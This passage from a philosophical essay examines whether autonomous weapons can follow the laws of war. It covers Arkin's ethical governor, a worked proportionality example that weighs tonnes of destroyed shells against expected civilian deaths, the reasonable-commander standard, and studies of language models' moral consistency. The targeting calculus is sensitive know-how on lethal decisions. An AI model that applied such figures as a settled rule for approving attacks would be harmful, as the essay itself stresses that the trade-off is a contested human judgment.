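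The group built a prototype of the governor in MissionLab, a robot simulator, and devised test scenarios for it there. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype of a companion program that advises people about their responsibility before a mission. Nobody had built a robot that could supply the governor with reliable facts. Arkin and colleagues assume that the robot can identify targets accurately, and admit that existing technology could not do this in most situations. A simulation can test whether the rules block the right attacks when given accurate facts, but not whether a robot in a real street would gather those facts accurately.

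Schneier's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* quotes an earlier report by Arkin on the design, which described its first steps as "very preliminary and subject to major revision". When the science writer Hyman asked whether the US Defense Department meant to use the work, Arkin told him to ask the department.

The governor also has a procedure for proportionality. It searches the available weapons, aiming patterns and release positions for the combination most likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. Somebody must already have set a limit on how much harm is acceptable for a target of that importance. If the harm would still exceed that limit, the governor tries a less powerful weapon, and if no weapon will do, it blocks the attack.

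### A bridge, a convoy and some civilians

Suppose an autonomous drone finds ten enemy trucks about to cross a bridge that townspeople also use. The trucks carry 100 tonnes of shells, so they are military objects and the rule of distinction allows the drone to attack them. A roof over the footpath hides some of the people on the bridge, so the drone has to estimate the number of civilians from its camera and its records of traffic at that hour. It calculates a 50 percent chance that 2 civilians are there, a 30 percent chance that 6 are, and a 20 percent chance that 20 are. The expected number of civilians is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 20 = 6.8.

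The drone has three weapons. A bomb would bring down the bridge and kill about three-quarters of the civilians on it, rockets would kill about half of them, and guided missiles aimed at single trucks would kill about a quarter. The drone can also estimate how many shells each weapon would destroy on average.

| Weapon | Shells destroyed (tonnes) | Civilians killed | Tonnes destroyed per civilian killed |
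|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | 90 | 5.1 | about 18 |
| Rockets | 50 | 3.4 | about 15 |
| Guided missiles | 60 | 1.7 | about 35 |

A computer can do all of this arithmetic. It can also reject the rockets without moral judgment, because the missiles would destroy more shells and kill fewer people. Arkin's governor carries out this kind of search, which helps with the legal duty to take feasible precautions.

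The computer can't choose between the bomb and the missiles in the same way, because the bomb would destroy more shells but also kill more people. It also can't determine whether either attack is better than letting the convoy go. To decide, it needs an exchange rate, the number of tonnes an attack must destroy for each civilian it kills. At a rate of 10 tonnes, neither attack is excessive. At 25 tonnes the bomb is excessive and the missiles aren't, and at 50 tonnes both are. Additional Protocol I uses the word "excessive" but gives no rate. A better camera would help the drone count the people on the bridge, but wouldn't help it choose a rate.

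Tonnes of shells are also a poor measure of military advantage. The shells might kill forty soldiers if the enemy plans to attack at dawn, but nobody if a ceasefire starts at midnight. A good enough model of the war might estimate how many soldiers they would kill. The computer would then have to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' lives, and the treaty gives no ratio for that either.

The averages also don't show how widely the possible death tolls vary. The bomb has a one-in-five chance of killing about 15 people. One commander might accept an attack that was certain to kill five but refuse to risk killing 15, and another might do the opposite. The treaty refers to harm that "may be expected" but does not specify whether an attacker should go by the average or give extra weight to the worst case.

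Defining "excessive" more carefully might not help much. *Double Elevation* (Kalpouzos, 2020) cites the legal scholar Adil Haque's view that disagreements about proportionality are "substantive, not semantic". Two officers can mean the same thing by "excessive" and still disagree about how many civilian deaths a given military advantage justifies.

### The reasonable commander

The law does not specify how much harm to civilians a given military advantage can justify, so lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have decided. A committee reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the United Nations war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. It thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to weigh military advantage and harm to civilians the same way, and it suggested using the values of the "reasonable military commander".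 In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the information he had, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

Under this standard, a commander who attacked the bridge isn't guilty merely because twenty people turned out to be under the roof, if he couldn't have known they were there. But sincerely believing that the shells were worth 500 lives is not a defense.

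"Decide as a reasonable commander would" is too vague to program directly, but the standard allows for disagreement, which makes the programmer's task easier. Suppose that reasonable commanders in this war would use rates from 10 to 30 tonnes per death. A drone with a fixed rate of 30 would reject the bomb and fire the missiles, and all of those commanders would agree that the missiles weren't excessive. The drone doesn't have to match any particular commander if it is at least as cautious as all of them. But the range depends on the state of the war. A rate of 30 would be far too permissive on the eve of a ceasefire, and somebody would have to notice that and raise it.

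The standard applies to the person who uses the drone. If he launched it six hours before it found the convoy, he had to judge in advance whether its settings would lead to excessive harm on bridges he had never seen.

### Schieman's three difficulties

Proportionality may be the hardest rule to write as code, but Schieman, of the US Military Academy at West Point, finds three difficulties that affect the law as a whole.

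The law contains rules of very different kinds. Some are so concrete that anyone who understands them knows how to apply them. Schieman's example is a rule from his childhood: if the dishwasher is empty, rinse your dish and put it in. Others, such as "Always treat people with respect," cover countless situations without describing any. Laws range between these extremes, and some forbid things while others permit them. In the law of armed conflict, the ban on attacking an ambulance marked with a red cross is fairly close to the dishwasher rule, and the duty to treat prisoners humanely is closer to the rule about respect.

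This seems the least serious of his difficulties. Arkin's governor handles prohibitions and obligations separately, and an army can leave the most abstract duties to people. For example, a drone that never guards prisoners doesn't need a rule about how to treat them.

Schieman's next difficulty is that the meanings of words shift. For operations at sea or in the air, Additional Protocol I requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. Depending on how strictly someone reads "reasonable", this can be very restrictive or hardly restrictive at all. Schieman cites research suggesting that people judge what is reasonable by social norms and context, so the meaning may vary from one community to another. The same problem arises when he tells his son "Don't hit people". He means something like "never hit anyone unless they are physically harming you", and even that isn't quite right.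 Adding "unless it is strictly necessary" would bring back McDowell's problem, because the boy would need judgment to apply the exception.

Schieman's last difficulty is that people have to apply rules together. The 1907 Hague Regulations prohibit killing or wounding enemies "treacherously". Under the US Army's 1956 field manual, this prohibits assassination, which a reader might not guess from the wording. A programmer could copy that interpretation from the manual, but another of his examples is harder to program. The 1949 Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that display a red cross or red crescent. In counter-insurgency campaigns, rules of engagement have often allowed soldiers to fire on unmarked civilian vehicles, even ones that seemed to be providing life-saving care, because fighters used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence.

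A weapon that checked only for the emblem could fire at an unmarked pickup truck full of wounded men. But the emblem is meant to protect care for the wounded, and the men may be hors de combat. Deciding whether to fire would require working out who was in the truck, what else it was carrying, and why the army had made an exception for unmarked vehicles.

Schieman doesn't claim that engineers can never overcome these difficulties, since human beings have. He has some sympathy for the reply that a weapon needn't follow the law as long as it complies with it, but he points out that one can comply with a rule by accident. As he types, he complies with an imaginary rule that people must wear shoes at the computer, though the rule has no influence on him and he might stop complying at any time. This is a good reason to distrust a weapon that has merely happened to act lawfully so far, but it doesn't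 count against the governor, because the governor's rules determine which attacks it blocks.

### Is part of the law beyond calculation?

Kalpouzos, a legal scholar, thinks lawyers are wrong to treat autonomous weapons as a question of compatibility, taking the rules as given and waiting to see whether engineers can build a machine that applies them. He mentions that two authors tried in 2019 to express distinction, proportionality and precautions as mathematical formulas, although they warned against reducing targeting to "mechanical deterministic calculations". Kalpouzos argues that the law of armed conflict is "irreducible", meaning that its value lies in what nobody can express in computational form.

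Part of Kalpouzos's argument follows Dreyfus, who held that we notice what matters in a situation because we have human bodies, needs and upbringings. Kalpouzos concludes that a machine without these, even one that learns, could only imitate judgment. But a good enough imitation might still protect the people on the bridge.

The rest of Kalpouzos's argument is about what we should let machines do. The computer scientist John McCarthy once asked what judges know that we can't tell a computer, and answered "nothing". Joseph Weizenbaum, another computer scientist, called the question "a monstrous obscenity". Kalpouzos's own reason is that rules such as proportionality combine conflicting values, and he thinks that people who use violence on behalf of others should take responsibility for interpreting those rules in each situation. If programmers settle the interpretation in advance, it looks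 to soldiers like an objective fact. An operator who sees "missiles permitted" on a screen may not realise that somebody chose the number 30.

This is a real danger, but a number in a program can also be easier to examine than a commander's intuition. A government could publish it, and lawyers could argue about it before anyone was killed. A commander who decides that the missiles are acceptable and the bomb isn't has implicitly chosen a rate between 18 and 35 tonnes. So the bridge example supports a narrower claim than Kalpouzos's. The law leaves people to decide how much a civilian life should count, and calculation can't make that decision, but it can apply the decision once they have made it.

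Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, argues that a programmer who codes ethics into a weapon must first choose a moral framework, and that Kant's ethics, utilitarianism and just war theory would give the weapon different instructions. Programmers who code only the law still face this choice. Arkin's governor, for example, treats some prohibitions as inviolable and then minimises harm in a utilitarian way. Bellaby adds that international law often limits what people may do without prescribing what they should do. The law may allow the drone to attack the convoy, but someone still has to decide whether it should. The governor gets that answer from the rules of engagement, so officers must have thought of such cases in advance.

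Bellaby thinks such rules would require perfect knowledge of every situation the weapon might meet. A weapon that extrapolates from known cases is guessing, and its guesses get worse as new cases become less familiar. Like Furlan, he exaggerates how much the programmer must foresee, since a finite rule can cover situations that nobody imagined. A weapon can also usually hold its fire, unlike the driverless car in one of Bellaby's examples, which must either hit a child or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger. The law of armed conflict forbids many attacks but hardly ever requires one, so a drone that refuses to fire in every doubtful case will rarely break the law, although soldiers who were relying on it may die. But, as Sparrow pointed out, the drone has to recognise which cases are doubtful.

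### MacIntosh's case for automation

MacIntosh argues that people who value the rule of law should want to automate as much of it as possible. The rule of law aims for everyone to live under principles that officials apply impartially, but human officials are biased, weak-willed and easily tired. Programmers have these failings too, but they can work at leisure while colleagues, overseers and interest groups check what they do. MacIntosh imagines that we want to arm one side in a civil war but fear that it would use the weapons for revenge as well as to win. Giving that side autonomous weapons we programmed ourselves might spare more lives and make a lasting peace more likely.

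MacIntosh admits that this may depend on what law is. On the rote conception, applying the law means applying clear rules literally, which suits a machine. On the deliberation conception, it means arguing about how ambiguous rules apply to disputed cases. MacIntosh thinks machines could manage even this, because "good enough is all that law ever is". In one of his examples, a human interviewer rates each offender's remorse from one to ten, and a program gives lighter sentences for higher scores. We might come to find this acceptable, though it sounds crude. He also imagines a program that picks at random among the interpretations put forward in a case until it finds one it can support from statutes and earlier decisions. If we didn't know how it worked, we might find its verdicts plausible.

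If we knew that two people in exactly the same position could get opposite verdicts, we would have grounds to complain, because the rule of law should prevent that kind of arbitrariness. A drone with a fixed exchange rate between civilian deaths and military advantage would avoid this problem by applying the same rate to every bridge. An officer who lost three of his men yesterday might be more willing to accept civilian deaths today, but the drone's rate would stay the same. This seems to be the best form of MacIntosh's argument as it applies to weapons.

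MacIntosh also proposes "WebGeneral", a program in which platoon leaders would enter the risk to soldiers, the risk to civilians and the importance of the target, and which would then authorise or refuse the mission. He thinks it would be easier to build than a robot soldier, because recognising objects is harder for machines than applying principles. But the platoon leader must make a difficult judgment about how important the target is, and the programmer must make another about how much that importance should count against civilian lives. WebGeneral would apply these judgments more consistently than tired officers do, but people would still have to make them.

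MacIntosh concedes that understanding law requires knowing that people should sometimes break it, and he doubts that there is always another law that specifies when. A machine that obeyed the law blindly would therefore not fully understand it. This matters less for a weapon than for a judge, because a weapon can refuse a cruel but lawful attack without breaking the law of armed conflict, and few people would want it to decide for itself when to ignore a prohibition. But it would still need a way to recognise that a lawful attack was cruel, as in the case of the child with the gun.

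### Commanders already use numbers

Defenders of automation can also reply that commanders already use numerical thresholds, and that a machine can use them too. The New York Times reported in July 2003 that, during the invasion of Iraq, American air commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any strike they thought likely to kill more than 30 civilians.

But the number 30 determined only who had to decide whether to strike. According to the same report, commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes, and Rumsfeld approved all of them. A strike below the threshold wasn't automatically lawful either. Killing five civilians to destroy a truckload of blankets might be excessive, while killing forty to stop an attack that would kill thousands might not be. So the threshold doesn't supply the exchange rate between civilian deaths and military advantage that is missing from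 the treaty.

An army could still give a machine a much stricter limit. It might send the drone only against large ammunition convoys and forbid any attack with more than a one-in-ten chance of killing a civilian. At the bridge, the drone would hold its fire and follow the trucks until they reached open country, and it might lose them. If its estimates were accurate, it could apply this rule without moral judgment, and its attacks would hardly ever be excessive. It would also pass up many attacks that a reasonable commander would order. An army that was losing would be tempted to raise the limit. Someone would then have to decide again how many civilian lives a convoy is worth.

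## Do machines that learn from examples escape the argument?

Arkin's governor blocks attacks by checking them against rules that people wrote. Purves and colleagues had machines of this kind in mind when they argued in 2015 that a machine could exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment were codifiable. But developers now train the most capable AI systems on examples instead of writing rules for them, and a system trained this way might judge well even if McDowell is right that nobody can write down what a good person knows.

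### Learning without being given the rule

A neural network is a program that takes a list of numbers describing a case and does a lot of simple arithmetic to produce another list, which is its answer. The network's weights determine how much each number affects the numbers calculated from it. To train a network, engineers start with random weights and give it cases that people have already labelled. Whenever its answer differs from the label, the training program changes each weight slightly, in whichever direction would have made the answer less wrong. After enough cases the answers usually match the labels, and if the training has gone well they also match on cases that weren't in the training set.

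Suppose guards at a checkpoint recorded what they did when men approached. On a quiet street, they stopped men who ran and let through men who walked. When there was shooting behind a man, they let him through if he was running for his life but stopped him if he was walking, since he might be the gunman.

| | Quiet street | Shooting behind him |
|---|---|---|
| Running | Stop | Let through |
| Walking | Let through | Stop |

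Running counts in favour of stopping a man in one column of the table and against it in the other, the kind of reversal Dancy describes. A program that gave running and shooting a fixed number of points each, and stopped anyone whose total passed a threshold, could not reproduce the table. Running alone would have to pass the threshold, and so would shooting alone. The two together would then pass it as well, so the program would stop people fleeing from gunfire.

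A network can reproduce the table because it has intermediate units between the input and the answer. During training, one unit may come to respond only to running on a quiet street and another only to walking away from gunfire, and the answer is "stop" if either responds. Nobody has to think of these combinations in advance. So even if Dancy is right that the same fact can count for an action in one case and against it in another, a machine can learn from such cases.

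With only four cases, anyone could write the rule down, but a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, has billions of weights. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, then adjust it using people's ratings of its answers. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) recall that until recently most people expected moral understanding in machines to require something else, such as programming a moral theory into them. They think ordinary training turned out to be enough for at least a certain kind of moral reasoning.

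### Two senses of "codifiable"

A trained network complicates the idea of a finite set of rules that one can apply without moral judgment. Its weights and arithmetic are finite, and a computer applies them without moral judgment, but few people would call a list of a billion numbers a statement of moral principles.

Moral judgment is *statable* if people could write it down as principles that others could use without further moral judgment. It is *computable* if some program would give the same verdicts as a good judge. A skill can be computable without being statable. You can recognise your mother in a crowd, for example, but you probably couldn't write instructions that would let a stranger do it. Phones can still recognise their owners' faces, because engineers trained a program on pictures of faces instead of trying to describe them.

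The premise that a machine could exercise moral judgment only if such judgment were codifiable is plausible if "codifiable" means "computable", since a computer can only do what some program makes it do. But McDowell and Dancy argue that moral judgment can't be stated as rules. The argument works only if "codifiable" means the same thing in both premises. Trained networks make the premise about machines doubtful if the word means "statable as rules". If it means "computable", critics need a new argument that no program could match a good judge, and most of them don't offer one.

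Furlan comes closest to showing that learning machines don't escape the argument. He holds that no finite set of rules could describe how moral facts depend on other facts. A program is also finite, so if he is right, no program gives the right verdict in every possible case. But a weapon can receive only a finite number of different inputs, because its sensors have limited resolution and its missions end. If each input has a right response, some program gives all of those responses, even if it just looks them up in an enormous table. This doesn't help anyone find the program. The practical question is therefore whether training can find one that is good enough, and the argument from patterns gives some reason to expect that there is a pattern for it to find.

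A particularist could accept all this. Sparks mentions in *Machines and Moral Judgment* that some researchers have considered building particularist machines, which would have to learn what is right without using moral principles.

### A case that no program can always get right

In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) try to show that there are moral choices no program can make. They adapt the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about whether to divert a runaway trolley from one group of people towards another.

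Englert and colleagues imagine an engineer who has written new software to control a railway switch. She used to be a villain and claims to have reformed. A guard suspects that the software will send a trolley into a group of workers on a certain date or after a certain sequence of signals. The engineer hands over the complete code, and the guard should release her if the software is safe and keep her in custody if it isn't. There is exactly one right choice, the code contains all the information that determines it, and nothing depends on chance. Englert and colleagues prove that a robot guard would still fail for some of the software she might hand over.

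The proof uses the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Suppose that a program called Checker always answered this correctly. Someone could write another program, Contrary, that takes the code of any program and uses Checker to test whether that program would finish if given its own code. Contrary then runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. When Contrary is given its own code, it runs forever if Checker's answer is that it will finish, and finishes if the answer is that it won't. Checker is wrong in both cases, so a program that always answers correctly cannot exist.

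In the railway case, the engineer could take any program and write switch software that runs it for a limited number of steps, with a higher limit for longer sequences of signals. The software sends the trolley at the workers if the program finishes within that limit, so it is dangerous if, and only if, the program would eventually finish. A robot that could always tell whether switch software is dangerous could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. This holds even if the engineer guarantees that her software always responds quickly.

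In the military version, terrorists have tampered with the autopilots of some cars and lorries. An army sends drones to land on suspicious vehicles and read their software. The drones must use deadly force if and only if the software is malicious, and no drone could get every case right.

It isn't clear that a human could do any better, and Englert and colleagues deliberately make no claim about that. If a human guard checks the code by following a method, a computer could presumably follow the same method, so she would fail in some cases too. She could beat every robot only if people could find out what programs do in a way that no program could copy, and the paper gives no reason to think they can. In practice, she would probably refuse to install any software that came without a proof of its safety, and a robot could do the same. Englert and colleagues recommend that regulators require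 manufacturers to supply such proofs for AI systems, in a form that a computer can check.

The guard's problem isn't really a moral one, either, because everybody agrees about what she should do if the software is dangerous. She doesn't know whether it is, and that is an empirical question. So the theorem shows that no program can always discover certain facts on which a moral choice may depend, but it doesn't show that moral judgment itself can't be computed.

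The theorem also concerns the worst case. Englert and colleagues admit that the cases in which a machine must fail may be rare and artificial, and that even defining a typical case is hard. Their theorem refutes any promise of a weapon that would never choose wrongly. They think this supports a ban, but they fear that a government might use it to excuse a massacre as a provably unavoidable error.

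### How well do language models judge?

Whether training can find a good enough program is an empirical question, and researchers have been testing language models on moral questions for several years. An early and much-cited test, ETHICS, asked models about scenarios meant to represent different moral theories. Another project, Delphi, trained a model on 1.7 million moral judgments from crowdworkers (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026, *Incoherent by Design?*). Both relied on ordinary people's answers, which aren't always a good standard. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, who trained as academic philosophers, relabelled a sample of the ETHICS questions in *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024). They disagreed with the official answer for 19 percent of the pairs about utilitarianism, and found that someone could answer 18 percent of the questions about duties just by knowing what is physically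 impossible.

Later tests look at reasoning as well as verdicts. For MoReBench, published in 2025, philosophers wrote lists of the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should make, and another language model judged whether an answer made them. The best models scored only about 60 to 75 percent. Zhu and Lazar suspected that the test was at fault. They asked models to write the list of points, as the philosophers had, instead of an essay. On 100 dilemmas, the lists by three leading models covered 83.6 to 89.0 percent of the philosophers' lists. The same models' essays had scored 68.2 to 71.9 percent.

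Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 percent of the philosophers' points broke MoReBench's rule that a point should be general enough for most good answers to include it. When Zhu and Lazar had these points rewritten, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 percent.

This is good evidence that the original scores were too pessimistic, but weaker evidence that the models judge well. More general points are easier to satisfy. A language model also did the scoring, and the two models that decided which points to rewrite, and how, were among the 13 tested. Nobody gave people the essay task, so, as Zhu and Lazar say, we can't tell whether a score of 60 percent would be better or worse than a person's. A very small model, Llama 3.2 3B, covered 81.2 percent of the philosophers' points in its lists, but its essays scored only 54.4 percent. Listing what matters may be easier than weighing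 it, as Ross thought it was with duties.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to this weighing. In its hypothetical example, a model helps choose between three military targets that would be equally useful to destroy. Hitting the first would make civilians watch soldiers die, hitting the second would damage an ally's tanks, and hitting the third would destroy a religious site. If the model rates the first as worse than the second, the second as worse than the third, and the third as worse than the first, it can't have chosen by finding the least bad option, because no ranking fits all three answers.

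In one study, researchers asked five models which of two briefly described wrongs, such as physical harm, unfairness or disloyalty, was worse, and measured the probability each model gave to each answer. They tested each model on six groups of wrongs, from more to less severe, with every pair in both orders, which produced 60 sets of choices. In 36 sets, a single ranking predicted the more probable answer for every pair. In only 8 did the model give at least 90 percent probability to every answer that fitted the ranking. Reversing the order of each pair changed the results in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of these, physical harm went from the worst of seven wrongs to the second least bad.

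When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers, four of the five models appeared to rank wrongs consistently, with physical harm as the worst and disloyalty as the least bad. Most people in an earlier experiment chose the same worst and least bad wrongs. But a model's averaged ranking didn't match its answers in any single set. A researcher who looked only at averages would have concluded that the models shared a stable and rather human set of values.

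Some of the variation may be harmless. A model might reasonably rank wrongs differently when the examples are more severe, and Dancy would expect a good judge to do so. A change that depends on which option came first is much harder to excuse, though Wasson and colleagues point out that people make the same mistake. Their study recorded the models' first word without letting them reason beforehand, and models that reason first may reach different conclusions.

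Such instability would remove one of the main attractions of automating a weapon, which is consistency. A drone that used a fixed ratio to weigh shells against civilian lives would at least treat every bridge alike, but a system that learned from examples might approve an attack because of the order in which its software listed the targets.

Nokhiz and colleagues tested whether models answer consistently when a question is reworded. They wrote four scenarios, including one about lying to a dying mother with dementia who keeps asking for her dead husband. Each scenario had three questions, one appealing to duties, one to consequences and one to virtues. They worded each question three ways and put all 36 versions to three small models. They translated the answers into formal logic and counted how many pairs contradicted each other. The rate was 25 percent for the questions about duties and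 22 percent for those about consequences, though the consequences figures they give for the individual scenarios average only 19 percent. For the questions about duties in the dying mother scenario, the rate reached 78 percent.

That figure represents only seven pairs out of nine. The questions also differed in more than wording. One described lying to the mother as breaking a universal duty, while another described telling her the truth as putting a rule above protecting her. In the example that Nokhiz and colleagues discuss, one answer leans towards the comforting lie but makes the right choice depend on motives and consequences. The other is undecided and makes the choice depend on weighing honesty against harm. These answers hardly seem contradictory, so the study by Wasson and colleagues is much better evidence of inconsistency.

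### What agreement with people can show

Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* claims that current models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. Even if that is wrong, the models' answers on tests match people's often enough to undermine the old confidence that no computer could do anything like moral reasoning. These results would be very hard to explain if a machine could approximate moral judgment only when that judgment could be stated as rules.

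Agreement with human verdicts is limited evidence of good moral judgment, however, because people can be wrong and a model that matched them perfectly would share their mistakes. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, criticise the tests for using prepackaged scenarios in which the morally important facts already stand out. A robot in a town would have to pick out such facts for itself, for example that the man on the roof is repairing it.

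A model may also reach the right verdict without responding to what makes it right. In a 2026 Nature paper, Julia Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the "facsimile problem", in which a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments underneath. The reasons a model gives don't settle whether it has moral competence. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports that 13 models, whatever their size, nearly always used the language of the highest stages of moral development, and that some gave justifications that didn't fit the actions they chose.

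The distinction between competence and performance matters even to someone who cares only about results. Haas and co-authors think that proof of competence would probably be "the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale", according to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of them works. Wittgenstein's pupil wrote 500 correct numbers that also fitted a rule other than "add 2". A model that agrees with people in a thousand test cases may likewise be following a different rule from theirs, and a commander needs to know what it will do in the next case.

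### Why developers prefer judgment to rules

Some developers of language models now give reasons much like McDowell's for not relying on rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says that rules "often fail to anticipate every situation", whereas good judgment "can adapt to novel situations and weigh competing considerations". It says that Anthropic trusts a capable model to use its judgment as one would trust an experienced professional. It also says that training on narrow rules can have bad side effects. A model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this wouldn't help the person, might learn more generally to protect itself instead of caring about the person it is talking to. A commentary in Lawfare calls the document Aristotelian to its core.

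OpenAI relies more on explicit rules. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that published rules let people see what the company intends and argue about it, and that "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make". But it denies that everything important about a model's behaviour will always be "reducible to explicit rules".

So both companies accept something like the claim that good judgment can't be fully stated, and neither concludes that machines can't have it. Their documents describe aims, so they don't show that either company has succeeded. They also provide little support for using trained judgment in weapons. Askell and colleagues wrote theirs for Anthropic's general-access models, and they say that clear rules make most sense when errors are so serious that people must be able to predict and evaluate what the model does. Killing the wrong person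 is surely such an error. Even for a chatbot, they keep a few absolute prohibitions. An army could likewise combine trained judgment with a governor that blocked any attack on people who had surrendered.

### Unfamiliar cases and unreadable weights

A critic can accept that machines learn from examples but argue that what they learn will fail in unfamiliar cases. OpenAI concedes that a model can give the right outputs in training "for unintended reasons" and then behave in unintended ways in new situations. Suppose nearly all the surrendering soldiers in a weapon's training pictures stood on open ground in daylight. The network may have learned partly to recognise the light, and might then fire on a man who raises his hands in a cellar. Irrelevant details can also affect moral judgments. Zhu and Lazar cite work in which incidental emotional context shifted models' judgments by more than 30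 percent, even in fairly clear cases. An enemy would also have a strong reason to look for situations that confuse the weapon.

Such failures are a serious reason for caution, but not an objection of principle. Better training and testing might reduce them, and human judgment can also fail in completely new circumstances.

Another disadvantage of learned judgment is that people can't read it. Lawyers can examine a fixed exchange rate between shells and civilian lives, but a trained network may contain no such number. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers can trace some causes inside smaller models, but not well enough to confirm that a verdict rests on morally important considerations. The theorem of Englert and colleagues is also relevant, because no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever do some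 forbidden thing. Engineers can still design a particular weapon so that they can prove something useful about it, such as that it will never fire outside a marked area.

Critics could therefore use the anti-codifiability thesis to argue instead that if moral judgment can't be written as rules, a machine that has it will have it in a form nobody can inspect, and we shouldn't trust such a machine to kill. This seems a better argument than the original, since it doesn't depend on what machines can never do. But we can't inspect an officer's judgment either, and we let her command troops after training her and watching how she behaves.

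### Taking part in a moral practice

We may have better grounds for trusting the officer than the machine. On the view McDowell took from Cavell, we can be confident about how other people will apply a word to new cases because we share their responses. A machine hasn't grown up among us, so we can't assume it will apply "cruel" to them as we would.

In *Can Machines Act Ethically?*, Ball, Helliwell and Rossi (2025) approach the question through McDowell. They point out that his view is in tension with a common assumption about rationality, that nobody could act consistently without following a general rule. McDowell regards this assumption as a prejudice. Even so, his view may not favour machines that learn from cases. They too go on to new cases without consulting a principle, but for a Wittgensteinian, what counts as going on in the same way depends on a practice that people share, and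 it is unclear whether a machine takes part in it.

If the worry is that an outsider's verdicts will eventually diverge from ours, the way language models are trained partly addresses it. They learn from an enormous record of what people have found kind, funny or outrageous, so their training reflects the shared responses that Cavell had in mind. Whether this is enough to prevent that divergence is again something to test.

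The worry may instead be that a machine can match our verdicts without judging. If two dinner guests disagree about whether it was kind to pay for a poorer friend, either can come to see that he was wrong, feel ashamed and treat his friends differently. A model can produce an apology, but it is hard to see what it would be ashamed of. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that current models lack moral competence if that requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Sparks similarly argues that a system trained to predict people's moral verdicts isn't making moral judgments. Someone who makes them can ask whether any goal is right to pursue, including the one he was trained to pursue. Sparks sees no reason why a machine could never do this, but nobody yet knows how to build one that does.

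If Sparks is right, trained networks show only that a machine might give the same verdicts as a person with good moral judgment. They don't refute the claim that machines can't exercise such judgment themselves. Critics of autonomous weapons would then have to explain why giving the same verdicts isn't enough, which depends on whether it matters that a machine has no moral reasons of its own.

### Conscious or not

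Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, argue that intelligent machines will pose serious difficulties whether or not they are conscious. If they aren't, they will plausibly lack capacities, such as empathy, that people need for moral decisions. That worry fades if they are conscious, but they may then have moral standing, which would make it troubling to create them to do our bidding. A conscious robot sent to clear a town, for example, would be something like a conscript designed to obey.

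A defender of autonomous weapons would presumably say that the weapons needn't be conscious. Good moral decisions may require empathy, or empathy may just be how people usually arrive at them. So far, language models seem quite good at listing the considerations that matter but unreliable at weighing them. Nobody knows whether consciousness would help with the weighing. But if a better-trained model weighed them well without being conscious, critics could no longer object that its lack of empathy made its decisions unreliable.

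If the machine is conscious, the objection is one of principle, because it concerns what we would be doing to the machine rather than how well it fights. Armies have no obvious reason to want a conscious weapon. But nobody knows what makes something conscious, so an army that only wanted a weapon with better judgment might build a conscious one without realising it.

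## If a machine always chose correctly, would its lack of moral reasons matter?

Suppose engineers perfected the robot that clears a town one house at a time, so that it never shot anyone the wisest soldier would have spared. It would no longer matter much whether moral judgment could be written as rules. Purves and colleagues raise a second objection for this case, arguing that whoever decides matters of life and death must decide for the right reasons, and that a machine can't because it doesn't act for reasons at all.

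Acting for the right reasons means doing the right thing because of what makes it right. *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki, 2021) repeats an example from the philosophers Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum. You might give Mary flowers to cheer her up, or to make her boyfriend jealous. She gets the same flowers either way, but the first act is generous and the second is spiteful. If reasons matter this much when giving someone flowers, it would be surprising if they didn't matter when killing someone.

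The argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who decides to kill in war must do so for the right reasons.
2. An autonomous weapon decides whom to kill.
3. A machine can't act for reasons, so it can't act for the right ones.
4. So there is a pro tanto reason not to use autonomous weapons, even if they always choose correctly.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. In a 2017 chapter summarised on PhilPeople, Talbot, Jenkins and Purves argue that deontological requirements apply only to moral agents, and that robots without consciousness probably aren't moral agents. If they are right, a robot can't violate a duty to act for the right reasons, and any fault would lie with the people who used it. So the argument needs another premise, that people shouldn't hand decisions about killing to something that can't make them for the right reasons. Purves and colleagues support this premise with two imaginary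 soldiers, a racist and a sociopath.

### Can a machine act for a reason?

Philosophers disagree about what it is to act for a reason, and Purves and colleagues argue that machines can't do it on either of two popular accounts. The first, which Donald Davidson defended, explains acting for a reason through beliefs and desires. Suppose a soldier shoots a man who is aiming at a medic. The soldier's desire to protect the medic and his belief that shooting the man will do so together cause him to fire. If he had the same desire and belief but pulled the trigger because a loud noise startled him, he would have had a reason to fire but would not have fired for that reason.

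The robot may have something similar. Its stored estimate that the man is armed and its goal of protecting the medic together make it fire. But Purves and colleagues deny that the estimate is a belief and the goal a desire. Skerker and colleagues explain that beliefs and desires are mental states, which probably require some kind of phenomenal consciousness, meaning there is something it is like to be the creature that has them.

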